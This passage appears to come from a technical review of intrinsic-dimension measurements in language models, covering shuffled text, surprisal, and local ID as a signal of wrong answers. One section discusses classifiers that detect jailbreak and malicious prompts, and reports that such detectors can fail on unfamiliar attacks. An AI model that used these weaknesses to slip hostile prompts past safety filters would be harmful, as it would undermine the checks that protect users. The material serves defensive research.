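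The middle layers of Pythia 160M are exceptions to this contrast. Fewer than 50 components accounted for 99% of the variance in shuffled text there, because a few coordinates had extremely large values. Lee and colleagues' evidence that shuffling raises linear dimension comes from the 99% count, and may not apply to the participation ratio or effective rank. They tried the participation ratio but set it aside because it gave values below the ID, which they considered impossible. The ratio can fall below the ID, however, when a few directions have most of the variance.

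### An earlier result in the opposite direction

*Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023) was the first study to relate a corpus's perplexity to its ID, and its results were closer to the hypothesis. It ran three OPT models on more than two dozen datasets, including tweets, news articles, Java code and French Wikipedia. It used ESS to estimate the ID of last-token hidden states and took the highest value at any layer, which was usually below 100. Datasets with higher perplexity tended to have higher ID, with rank correlations of 0.66, 0.49 and 0.51 from the smallest model to the largest. For most datasets, ID varied fairly little across layers, without the middle-layer peak found in later work.

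This positive correlation is compatible with the later study's negative correlation between surprisal and peak height. The 2023 correlations compare datasets within one model, while the later one also compares models, and a better model can have both lower surprisal and a higher peak on the same text.

The shuffling results are harder to reconcile. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found that reordering the tokens within each WikiText passage slightly raised the intrinsic dimension, and that replacing every token with a random one raised it more.

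| Study | What the researchers reordered | Estimator | Effect on ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) | Tokens within each passage | ESS, highest layer | Slight rise |
| Cheng and colleagues (2024) | Tokens across the whole corpus | GRIDE | Fall in the middle layers |
| Lee and colleagues (2024) | Words within each sentence | TwoNN | Fall |

The choice of estimator is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the 2023 rise generally appeared with other estimators too. The shuffling method is also unlikely to explain it, since Lee and colleagues also reordered words within each text. The 2023 passages could be much longer, but longer texts made the fall larger in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

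The final token may be part of the explanation. If most of the original WikiText passages ended in a full stop or a line break, shuffling them would have put many different tokens at the end, which can raise the ID when some of those tokens are rare. Shuffling everything except the final token would test this.

Alternatively, ID may rise with difficulty only while the model can still parse the text. Baroni and colleagues found that more complex grammatical sentences tended to have both higher surprisal and higher ID, at least in some layers. Complex sentences may give the model more to represent than simple ones do, and random words may give it less. If so, surprisal alone would not predict whether ID goes up or down.

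### One shuffled text among normal ones

All three studies treated the shuffled texts as a separate point cloud, so the results describe how shuffled texts differ from one another. A system that screens for unusual inputs would instead have to detect one strange text among many normal ones. That text could have a high local ID just because it is far from the others, even if a corpus of similarly strange texts would have a low ID. Corpus-level ID also doesn't measure how the tokens within a text are arranged, and Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling raised the ID at that level.

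## Surprising prompts raise the dimension measured across their own tokens

Shuffling a prompt's tokens raises its intrinsic dimension (ID), and prompts that a model predicts badly tend to have a higher ID than those it predicts well. Viswanathan and colleagues found both effects, which are the most direct support for the hypothesis that uncertain inputs have higher dimension. They first reported them in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) and published a much revised version in 2026.

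The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B on 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, which mixes text from 22 sources. Their main results use GRIDE with each token's second and fourth neighbours. They repeated the main experiments with ESS and with TLE, a relative of the MLE that also uses the distances between a point's neighbours.

### Shuffling a prompt in steps

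Viswanathan and colleagues cut a 1,024-token prompt into equal blocks and shuffled them. They used 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 blocks, so block length ranged from 256 tokens down to one. With 256-token blocks, nearly every token still follows the same words as in the original. Four-token blocks preserve short phrases but few sentences, and one-token blocks preserve only how often each token appears. The original and its five shuffled versions contain the same tokens, so neither length nor vocabulary can explain a difference in ID between them.

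They ran all six versions of an extract from a scientific paper through Llama. At every level of shuffling, the ID peaked in the early to middle layers, and the peak was higher the more they shuffled the text. Averaged over all 2,244 prompts, the fully shuffled copies also had a higher peak than the originals. Results were similar in Llama, Mistral and Pythia for six randomly chosen prompts, each shuffled into 20 random orderings. The other two estimators agreed with GRIDE. The evidence for a gradual rise comes from only a few prompts, but the difference between intact and fully shuffled text is well supported.

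Tokens can have a higher ID without being more widely scattered. In the first version of the paper, Viswanathan and colleagues also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The average similarity between the tokens of an ordinary prompt was close to zero. Shuffling raised both the ID and this average, so the hidden states of shuffled text pointed in more similar directions.

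Shuffling raises the ID estimate by making a token's nearest neighbours more nearly equidistant from it. Around the peak, tokens in shuffled prompts also kept fewer of the same neighbours from one layer to the next. Both changes are compatible with hidden states that vary in more directions, but also with a simpler loss of structure. In coherent text, a token may have one very close neighbour, such as another mention of the same person in a similar sentence, and this lowers the estimate. If shuffling pushes that neighbour away, the estimate rises even if the hidden states as a whole vary in no more directions than before.

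### Replacing words at random

Shuffling changes the order of the words but keeps the words themselves. To test the effect of changing the words instead, Viswanathan and colleagues replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in WikiText passages, in steps of 10%, with random words unrelated to the text, leaving the rest in place. They ran the passages through Llama and compared the ID at three GRIDE scales. The ID was already higher with 10% of the words replaced, and it levelled off at about 40% to 60%.

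The early rise suggests that ID is sensitive to fairly mild corruption. A random word is usually harder to predict than the original, even in a garbled passage, so average surprisal probably keeps rising as more words are replaced. If so, ID follows surprisal only until the plateau, which would weaken the case for a close link between them. Random replacement also adds new words to the passage, so a richer vocabulary could explain some of the rise in this test, though not in the shuffling test.

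Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, ran a similar test on the small model Pythia 410M using a linear measure, the von Neumann entropy of the hidden states within a prompt. This entropy is high when the tokens spread evenly over many directions. Making more of the tokens random raised it, mainly in the first few layers, while making more of them repetitions lowered it sharply in the middle layers. Random tokens are surprising and repeated ones are easy to predict, so both results fit the hypothesis at the level of a prompt.

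The entropy measured by Skean and colleagues and neighbour-based ID respond similarly to random tokens, but they vary differently across layers on ordinary text. The entropy dips in the middle of Pythia, and the dip deepens during training, whereas neighbour-based ID peaks in the early to middle layers. This difference could arise if the hidden states in the middle layers spread unevenly over a surface with many bends.

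### Why shuffling has opposite effects on a prompt and a corpus

Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowers the ID of the last tokens of many texts. To see whether the choice of point cloud explains the difference, Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small scale with their own documents in Llama. They took a 20-token passage from the middle of each of the 2,244 documents and measured the ID of the passages' last-token hidden states, with the tokens in each passage either in order or shuffled. The ID peak was more prominent for the ordered passages. With the same model, documents and estimator, shuffling therefore lowered the corpus-level ID and raised the prompt-level ID.

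A prompt typically has an ID of about 10, while a corpus has an ID of about 40. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute this gap to the content that a prompt's tokens share. The tokens in a recipe for lentil soup refer to different ingredients and steps, but they all come from an English recipe about soup, so the directions that represent language, genre and topic hardly vary within the text. A collection that contains the recipe, a court ruling and a Java program also varies along those directions.

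Shared content may also explain why shuffling raises the dimension measured within a prompt but lowers it across a corpus. In coherent text, neighbouring tokens belong to the same phrase and line of thought, so their hidden states vary together. Shuffling puts each token in an arbitrary context, which lets the hidden states within the prompt vary more independently. Across a corpus, shuffling leaves the model fewer distinctions to extract, so the hidden states of different passages' last tokens differ in fewer ways.

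This account fits both results, but it needs two mechanisms, because less shared content cannot by itself both raise and lower the dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues say that a corpus has a high ID because its texts have little content in common, but also that shuffling a corpus lowers its ID because its last tokens become less likely to share content. For single prompts, they point to the correlation between ID and surprisal, but this mostly describes the effect rather than explaining it.

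A prompt built from fifty unrelated but grammatical passages could separate the mechanisms. Most of its words would be fairly easy to predict, so its ID should rise only slightly if ID depends on surprisal. If shared content keeps a prompt's ID low, this prompt should have a high ID.

### Surprisal and dimension in ordinary text

Shuffled text is an extreme case, so Viswanathan and colleagues also tested whether ID varies with surprisal in normal text. At each layer, they correlated the logarithm of each prompt's ID with its average surprisal. The correlation was positive in all four models from the early layers onwards, and in Llama it was positive with all three estimators. It was weaker when GRIDE used only the first and second neighbours. All the correlations had p-values below 0.01, but with 2,244 prompts even a correlation of 0.06 would meet that threshold, so the size of the correlations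 matters more than their p-values.

For OPT, the rank correlation was 0.69 with TwoNN and 0.73 with GRIDE at the fourth and eighth neighbours. In 2023, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found lower corpus-level correlations for the same model, 0.51 with ESS and 0.13 with TwoNN (p = 0.5).

The correlation appears in early layers, long before the model computes the probabilities that determine surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues note that prompts with a high ID in one layer tend to have a high ID in the last layer too, with correlations above 0.6. But the correlation would also appear early if some property of the text raised both ID and surprisal. This is likely in the Pile, which includes very different kinds of writing. Computer code, for example, repeats the same names and patterns, which makes it easy to predict and may also give its tokens close neighbours. A correlation over the whole collection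 could then come largely from differences between code and prose. The shuffling test rules out this explanation for its own result because it compares each text with a shuffled version of itself, but it provides little evidence about normal text.

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, concluded instead that ID and entropy are essentially uncorrelated, apart from some dependence among texts with very low ID. They estimated the persistent-homology dimension of texts of at least 150 tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. This dimension was correlated with the model's loss (surprisal), but only weakly once they normalised the loss by text length.

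The Pile prompts were all 1,024 tokens long, so length cannot explain the correlation among them. The two studies also used different estimators, models and texts, and any of these could explain why their results differ. The exception for low-ID texts suggests one possible explanation. Pedashenko and colleagues found that repetitive texts had the lowest dimension, and such texts are also easy to predict. If the Pile contains more of them than a collection of essays, news and reviews does, they could produce much of the Pile's correlation. Measuring the correlation separately for code, scientific papers, web pages and the other sources would show whether it holds within a single kind of text.

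### From hidden states to entropy

Viswanathan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the correlation, based on how a model turns its final hidden states into predictions. The model multiplies each final hidden state by a fixed matrix, which produces one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

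$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The argument has three links:

- **Hidden states to logits.** Multiplication by a matrix is a linear operation, which cannot add dimensions and removes them only if it flattens the cloud in some direction. In Llama, the correlation between the log ID of the final hidden states and the log ID of the logits was 0.98.
- **Logits to entropy.** Logits that vary along more directions may correspond to predictions spread over more alternatives. Here the correlation was 0.6, so a prompt's log ID accounts for about 36% of the variation in its average entropy.
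- **Entropy to surprisal.** Averaged over 1,024 tokens, the two were nearly equal.

Only the middle link is in doubt. To support it, Viswanathan and colleagues work out an idealised case. Suppose that only $D$ tokens are possible, and that each prediction is a random way of dividing the probability among them, with all divisions equally likely. The expected entropy, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is then

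$$\langle H\rangle = \left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1D\right)-1.$$

The expected entropy is 1.93 nats for $D=10$ and 3.28 nats for $D=40$. Quadrupling $D$ adds 1.35 nats, close to $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. For large $D$, the expected entropy is about $\log D - 0.42$, so a correlation with the logarithm of ID makes sense.

In this formula, $D$ is the number of outcomes. The set of predictions has dimension $D-1$, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so with two outcomes, one probability determines the other. The difference is negligible at 40, but treating $D$ as a dimension assumes that dimension and entropy rise together. They must in the idealised case, because each new outcome adds both a direction in which the predictions can vary and another outcome over which each prediction can be spread. In a real model, a prompt's predictions can vary in many directions without any one of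 them being spread over many tokens. The values of 10 and 40 for prompts and corpora are also dimensions of hidden states, and there is no reason to read them as numbers of plausible next words. Viswanathan and colleagues note that the relation may not hold for other shapes.

### Counterexamples

Entropy alone does not determine dimension, as two simple examples show. Suppose all 1,024 tokens of a prompt lead to the same prediction, which gives 1,000 words an equal chance. The entropy is 6.9 nats at every position, but the predictions form a single point, so their dimension is zero. If the probability of one word varied slightly from position to position, the predictions would form a short line with a dimension of one, though the entropy would barely change.

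For the other cloud, suppose each of the 1,024 tokens leads to a different next word, predicted with 99.9% probability, while the other 1,023 words share the remaining 0.1% equally. The average entropy is only 0.015 nats. Yet the predictions are all the same distance apart, so a neighbour-based estimator would return an infinite dimension, and a linear measure would count 1,023 directions. Ordinary text contains many milder cases. After "the United", "et" or the first half of a long word, a model often assigns a high probability to a single next token, which is different in each case.

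Pedashenko and colleagues reach the same conclusion by changing the entropy of the predictions while keeping the cloud's shape. Multiplying all the final hidden states by the same number changes every distance in proportion, so the ID stays the same. It also scales the logits, which makes the predictions more or less confident. A suitable multiplier can bring the entropy to almost any value between zero and its maximum. Changing a chatbot's "temperature" setting scales its logits in the same way. In another example, reversing the sign of every coordinate turns nearly uniform predictions into nearly certain ones, although the new cloud is a mirror image of the original.

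They also imagine giving a surface a very slight thickness. Its dimension jumps from two to three, but its points hardly move, so their average entropy hardly changes. Since the average entropy changes smoothly while the dimension changes in jumps, it cannot depend on dimension alone.

These examples show that softmax does not force dimension and entropy to be related. As Pedashenko and colleagues acknowledge, the two could still be related in trained models, which produce only some of the possible clouds. The link between the logits' dimension and entropy is therefore empirical, and the evidence for it is the correlation of 0.6 in Llama.

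A further experiment suggests that the link is not consistent even within one model. The tuned lens estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. It applies a separately trained linear adjustment to that layer's hidden states, then uses the model's usual matrix and softmax. If softmax tied dimension to entropy, the ID at a layer should be correlated with the entropy of these early predictions. Viswanathan and colleagues found correlations above 0.5 in three sizes of GPT-2 from the early layers onwards, and in four sizes of Pythia from the middle layers. In Llama and OPT, there was no positive correlation until the late layers. Around layer 20 of Llama, the correlation was about −0.5, so prompts with a higher ID tended to have less spread-out predictions at that layer, even though their tokens were more surprising under the model's final predictions. They do not explain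 this result.

### Checks of constant density

Viswanathan and colleagues checked GRIDE's assumption of constant density in two ways. On six prompts in Llama, they found that the density is roughly constant out to about 20 neighbours.

They also made the plot that TwoNN is based on, which is a straight line if the density is constant. For the scientific-paper prompt, the points fell on a straight line at every layer. But with the second and fourth neighbours, which their main results use, the line was no longer straight.

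This failure is weaker evidence against the assumption than it seems. A straight line is the right prediction only for the first and second neighbours. For the second and fourth, GRIDE's formula implies that the share of tokens with a distance ratio above $\mu$ is

$$1-F(\mu) = 3\mu^{-2d}-2\mu^{-3d},$$

whose logarithm is curved even when the density is perfectly constant. A proper test would compare the tokens with this curve. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude only that they need a more sophisticated test. At the scale of their main results, then, the assumption has the support of the neighbour counts, and the plot neither confirms nor refutes it.

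### Detecting malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues tried to use ID to recognise malicious prompts before the model answers. Many of these prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to make a model ignore its safety rules. The researchers used up to 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens from three public datasets, which they call Malicious, Jailbreak and Attack. They gave a linear classifier only the prompt's ID at each layer of Llama, training it on 80% of a dataset and testing it on the rest, and repeated this with five different splits.

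The classifier was right 90% to 94% of the time. Two existing safety models did much worse on the same data, with Shield Gemma scoring 52% to 67% and Llama Guard 3 scoring 53% to 80%. That comparison favours the ID classifier, which was trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset, while the safety models applied general policies about harmful content.

A fairer comparison is with a linear classifier trained in the same way on the entropy of the tuned lens's predictions at each layer. It did better than the ID classifier on two of the datasets and far worse on the third. With shorter prompts, the pattern changed:

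| Dataset | ID, 500–1,000 tokens | Entropy, 500–1,000 tokens | ID, 100–200 tokens | Entropy, 100–200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 60% | 94% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 89% | 96% |

ID should do worse on short prompts because its estimate is less reliable when there are few tokens, but the Jailbreak results are still puzzling. In every length band below 500 tokens, the ID classifier scored between 59% and 68% and the entropy classifier between 88% and 98%. Above 500 tokens, the ID classifier scored higher. Nothing about the two measures suggests that entropy should become so much less useful in longer prompts, and the paper's text gives the entropy classifier's score as 90% to 95% throughout. The Jailbreak figures are therefore a poor basis for claiming that ID has an advantage.

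On the other two datasets, entropy usually did as well as the ID classifier or better. The exception was prompts of 500 to 600 tokens, where the ID classifier reached 97% on both datasets and entropy reached 92% and 88%. These prompts were all of similar length, so the ID classifier cannot have relied on length alone.

The classifier may still have relied on the type of text. The Attack dataset contained only attacks, so Viswanathan and colleagues took benign examples from the Pile. An attack is usually a set of instructions addressed to a chatbot, whereas the Pile consists of documents such as web pages, papers and code. A classifier could tell the two apart without detecting anything malicious. Pedashenko and colleagues found that the dimension of a text varies with genre alone, averaging about 8 for scientific prose and about 10.5 for fiction.

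Classifiers trained directly on hidden states are known to have this weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers to recognise malicious prompts. The classifiers got more than 98% right on test prompts from the same datasets, but on two unfamiliar collections of malicious prompts they caught at most 43%, and in some cases almost none. They also mislabelled most malicious prompts that the researchers had made harmless without changing their form, such as "How to make a bomb" rewritten as "How to make a bread". A plain word-counting method did nearly as well on familiar data, which suggests that the classifiers had mostly learned typical phrasings.

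Those experiments did not use ID, and there is some evidence that the ID classifier works better on new data. Viswanathan and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the others, using only the first 15 layers, and report that it transferred well, particularly when trained on Malicious or Attack. But the classifier could also transfer by detecting a difference in text type, if the attacks in all three datasets are similar in style. High accuracy also doesn't imply that malicious prompts have a higher ID, since the classifier can give each layer a positive or negative weight. A stronger test would pair each attack with a harmless instruction of the same length and style.

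## Local dimension as a signal of wrong answers

A prompt-level estimate of intrinsic dimension (ID) needs hundreds of tokens, but the answer to a factual question may have only three or four. Local ID works for short answers because it compares an answer's last token with the last tokens of other answers. Yin and colleagues used it to predict which of a model's answers were wrong, and found that wrong answers tended to have a higher local ID. The effect almost disappeared when other researchers tested newer models.

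### Altered images

The idea came from image recognition. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) found that these images had a higher local ID than ordinary ones, especially in the last layers. They argued that an altered image lies just off the surface that normal images occupy, so its neighbours come from several such surfaces and span more directions. A classifier trained on the local ID at every layer recognised images from the strongest attack almost perfectly, even though each local ID was estimated from only 20 or 30 neighbours in a batch of 100 images.

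Within months, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) raised doubts about this kind of detector in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, which tested it on small colour photographs. It detected 89% of the altered images when the attack only just fooled the network, but about 40% when the attack made the network very confident in the wrong label. It detected at most 18% of the images from this attack when the attacker had designed them to fool a different network.

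### How the method works

Yin and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B and 13B on 2,000 questions from each of four sets. The questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA came without any supporting text, while those from CoQA and TydiQA came with a passage to read. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers every question, and the researchers record the hidden state of each answer's last token at every layer.
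2. At each layer, the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) gives each answer a local ID, based on its 500 nearest neighbours among the answers to the same question set.
3. The researchers add up the local IDs at each layer, find the layer with the highest total, and use the layer after it.
4. They rank the answers by their local ID at that layer, treating those with the highest values as the most likely to be wrong.

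The layer rule can be applied without knowing which answers are right. Yin and colleagues chose it because the method's performance rose and fell across the layers much as local ID did, but one or two layers later. They saw this pattern on the four question sets they also used to test the method, so the rule may work better on those sets than on others.

They also corrected for uneven density by extrapolating the MLE to a neighbourhood of zero radius. When fitting the curve, they gave less weight to neighbourhood sizes at which the estimate varied a lot between random resamples of the data. The correction raised the estimate for an artificial 20-dimensional point cloud from 15.5 to 20.3, but made little difference to how well the method detected wrong answers.

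To check the ranking, Yin and colleagues scored each answer with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that the answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. They counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of wrong answers that a detector catches against the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers have local IDs of 14 and 9, and three right answers have 12, 8 and 7. The wrong answer has the higher ID in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

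### Results on four question sets

Averaged over the four sets, local ID reached an AUROC of 0.746 on the 7B model and 0.764 on the 13B model. Semantic entropy was the next best method, with 0.694 and 0.736. It samples ten answers to each question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored only 0.540 and 0.576.

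An AUROC of 0.746 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher local ID about a quarter of the time. Local ID is therefore a useful signal, but a weak basis for trusting or rejecting any single answer.

Those averages come from prompts that contained no example questions. For two of the sets, Yin and colleagues also tried prompts with five examples, and the advantage over semantic entropy shrank or disappeared:

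| Model and question set | Local ID, no examples | Semantic entropy, no examples | Local ID, five examples | Semantic entropy, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.791 | 0.781 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.729 | 0.728 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | 0.775 | 0.736 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| 13B, HotpotQA | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.769 | 0.781 |

Examples show a model the expected length and form of its answers. The gap may have shrunk because part of local ID's original lead came from differences in the form of the answers, which the examples reduced.

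Local IDs are also hard to compare between tasks. In a side test, Yin and colleagues measured an ID of 8.7 for right answers and 12.0 for wrong ones on TriviaQA, but 14.0 and 16.1 on CoQA, where the questions are about a passage. A threshold that separated right from wrong answers on TriviaQA would therefore flag many right answers on CoQA as wrong.

### How local is a neighbourhood of 500?

With 500 neighbours out of 2,000 answers, each neighbourhood contains about a quarter of the data. The method worked worse with fewer neighbours and best when the neighbourhood included nearly the whole set. At that size, the estimate no longer describes a small patch around the answer.

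Local ID may measure how unusual an answer is rather than the dimension of the region it occupies, since the MLE is high for any isolated point. Wrong answers could then have a high local ID because they are far from all the others.

Another experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this explanation. They estimated the local ID of answers to one question set using neighbours from a different set. The AUROC was between 0.724 and 0.765, compared with 0.745 to 0.763 when the neighbours came from the same set. They take this as a sign that the method generalises. But when the neighbours of an answer about Australian geography are answers about unrelated passages, the estimate can hardly be the dimension of a surface on which trivia answers lie. It more likely reflects how far the answer is from the reference set.

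The strongest evidence for a real difference in dimension comes from TwoNN, which uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. In the same side test, it gave 10.1 for right answers and 15.5 for wrong ones on TriviaQA, but the gap was smaller on CoQA, at 16.2 and 17.8. Near-duplicates can also lower TwoNN's estimate, and right answers may contain more of them.

A simple check would be to rank the answers by their average distance to their neighbours. If this predicted errors as well as local ID does, local ID would add nothing. Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison for images and found that local ID did better than a measure of density. Yin and colleagues did not include a density measure among their alternatives.

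### Do errors mix human and model text?

Yin and colleagues suggest that wrong answers have a high ID because they combine a human-written question with a continuation that the model made up. Since the model's right answers also follow human-written questions, the explanation also assumes that right answers resemble human writing more closely than wrong ones do.

In their first test, they compared the model's wrong answers with human-written reference answers to the same TriviaQA questions, position by position. The reference answers had a lower ID throughout, with a sharp drop near the end. However, the two groups differed in who wrote them as well as in whether they were true, so either difference could explain the gap. Adding the model's own right answers would have helped to separate these explanations.

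In a second test, they gave the model the first half of the correct answer and let it write the rest. One question was who played the title role in the Flint films, and the correct answer was James Coburn. Without this help, the model answered "John Cusack", and when given "James" it continued with "Garner". The local ID at the last token was 4.8 for "James Coburn", 5.1 for "John Cusack" and 7.0 for "James Garner".

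In all five examples that Yin and colleagues print, the mixed answer has the highest ID at its last token. But every mixed answer is wrong, and some are barely words, such as "ZIP PER1" for "ZIP fastener". The high ID could therefore come from the implausible ending rather than the change of author. A better test would use questions where the model completes the half-answer correctly, because those answers should also have a high ID if mixing raises it.

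### Instruction tuning raises the dimension

Higher ID can also accompany better performance. Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to follow instructions, using 756 tasks with 200 examples each, and tested it every 300 steps. Over 3,000 steps, local ID and accuracy both tended to rise on TriviaQA and TydiQA. When accuracy dipped, ID dipped too, at steps 600 and 1,800 on TriviaQA and at step 1,800 on TydiQA. Yin and colleagues suggest using ID to choose which saved copy of a model to keep, though three dips are little evidence for this.

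*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that putting examples of a task in a model's prompt consistently gives a higher ID than fine-tuning the model on the task. The study also cites earlier work that found the opposite, so it is unclear which method gives the higher ID.

These findings are compatible with a higher ID for wrong answers, since training could raise the ID of every answer while wrong ones stay above right ones. But a high ID then has no fixed interpretation, because it may indicate an error within one model, while a rise during training may indicate improvement. Yin and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects richer representations, which is closer to the view that high dimension reflects successful processing than to their own account of errors.

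### Later tests

Local ID has done badly as a baseline in more recent comparisons. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and obtained an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 across several models. Local ID had an advantage in this test, because the researchers chose whether high or low values should indicate an error after seeing which worked better. A method that used labelled answers to find the relevant directions reached 0.78 to 0.94. However, the test used only 20 neighbours, and Yin and colleagues had found that small neighbourhoods work less well.

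In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested local ID on five question sets, using the original layer rule and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. (A "hallucination" is a fluent but false answer.) On TriviaQA, local ID scored 0.499 and 0.497, no better than guessing, whereas Yin and colleagues had reported 0.771 and 0.775.

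Part of the problem was that Llama often kept writing after it had answered, until it reached the limit of 30 tokens. The last token then belonged to a repetition or a digression. Wang, Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with each answer cut off after its first sentence. These are the averages over the five sets:

| Method | Llama, full answer | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, full answer | Mistral, first sentence |
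|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ID | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |

Cutting off digressions raised the scores of both entropy measures by about 0.2 on Llama, but raised local ID's score by only 0.05, so digressions explain little of local ID's weakness. The rule for choosing its layer explains some of it, because local ID would have done noticeably better at the best layer for each test set. The size of the test sets may also matter. They contained about 7,400 to 10,000 answers, so 500 neighbours would be a much smaller share of the data than in the original study.

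Local ID has also had limited success with generated images. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) used it to find flawed images from diffusion models and obtained an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66 on four datasets.

### Labels and answer length

The way researchers decide which answers are correct may also have inflated the original result. ROUGE-L, in its usual form, penalises long answers. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the model's six words matches, and the score is 0.29. Because the right answer then counts as wrong, a detector that responds to length would seem to detect errors.

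*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured this effect by scoring the same detectors twice, once with labels from ROUGE-L and once with labels from a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. Human raters agreed with the judge far more often than with ROUGE-L. In the most extreme case, switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowered the AUROC of perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584. Answers that the judge marked wrong also tended to be longer, so length is partly a real signal, but ROUGE-L exaggerated it.

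*The Illusion of Progress* did not test local ID. Yin and colleagues also labelled answers using a model that checked whether the reference answer implied the generated one. With these labels, local ID on the 7B model still reached 0.781 on TriviaQA and 0.735 on CoQA, ahead of the best entropy-based method at 0.758 and 0.671. This makes it unlikely that ROUGE-L alone produced their result. But these labels may also penalise length, because a short reference answer cannot imply the extra details in a long one. Comparing right and wrong answers of the same length would be more convincing.

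### Dimension as a guide to the right layer

Wang, Cao and colleagues mainly wanted to use ID to quickly choose which layer to probe for wrong answers. Their probe was a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the last token's hidden state. Such probes work best in the middle layers, but the best layer varies between models and question sets, and training a probe for every layer takes time.

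Their rule, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID), uses TwoNN to estimate the corpus-level ID of the answers at each layer. It then picks the earliest peak, skipping any that the ID soon climbs steadily past, usually judged over the next seven layers. Choosing the highest peak instead works less well because it sometimes lies near the end of the network. Wang, Cao and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, while the later one reflects the specific words the model is about to produce.

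With full answers, probes at the layer chosen by FEPoID had an average AUROC of 0.725 on Llama and 0.853 on Mistral. Probes at the layer with the highest ID reached 0.684 and 0.807. Training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out examples matched FEPoID on Llama and scored slightly lower on Mistral, at 0.846, but took about three times as long. FEPoID had a clearer lead in detecting errors in summaries, with 0.771 against 0.712 on Mistral.

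Here, ID describes the whole set of answers and gives no information about any single one. The probe finds the errors, and it needs thousands of labelled examples. A layer with high ID is useful because its hidden states contain more information about the answers, both right and wrong.

Cutting answers off after the first sentence raised the probes' average AUROC on Llama from 0.725 to 0.875 but hardly changed the ID at the chosen layers. Right and wrong answers became easier to tell apart because their hidden states formed more distinct groups, not because those states varied in more or fewer directions.

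*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) attributes the signal to a difference between the average positions of hidden states for right and wrong answers. With the best layer for each case, simple linear classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.963 on three datasets in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. SAPLMA, a trained classifier, reached 0.902 to 0.935, but it had averaged only about 0.62 in Yin and colleagues' experiments, which made local ID look better by comparison. The two studies used different datasets and layers, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that Yin and colleagues underestimated how well a hidden state's position distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

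### Spread over several answers

Another method measures dimension across several answers to the same question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) sample ten answers and compute the effective rank of their last-token hidden states at the middle layer. The effective rank is close to 1 if all ten answers mean much the same thing, and rises towards 10 if they differ.

Effective rank is closer to a direct measure of uncertainty than local ID is. It measures how much the model's answers to one question vary, as semantic entropy does, but without sorting the answers into groups by meaning. Local ID compares an answer with answers to other questions, so it depends on which other questions are used.

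Wang, Wei and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B and 13B chat models and Mistral 7B on four question sets. Effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. It averaged 0.764, 0.755 and 0.777 for the three models, but the best alternative averaged only 0.002 to 0.003 lower on each. The method's performance depends on how randomly the model samples its answers. For Mistral, the best version averaged about 0.777 at moderate temperatures. It averaged 0.677 at 0.1, where the answers hardly vary, and 0.644 at 2.0, where they vary even on questions the model can answer correctly.

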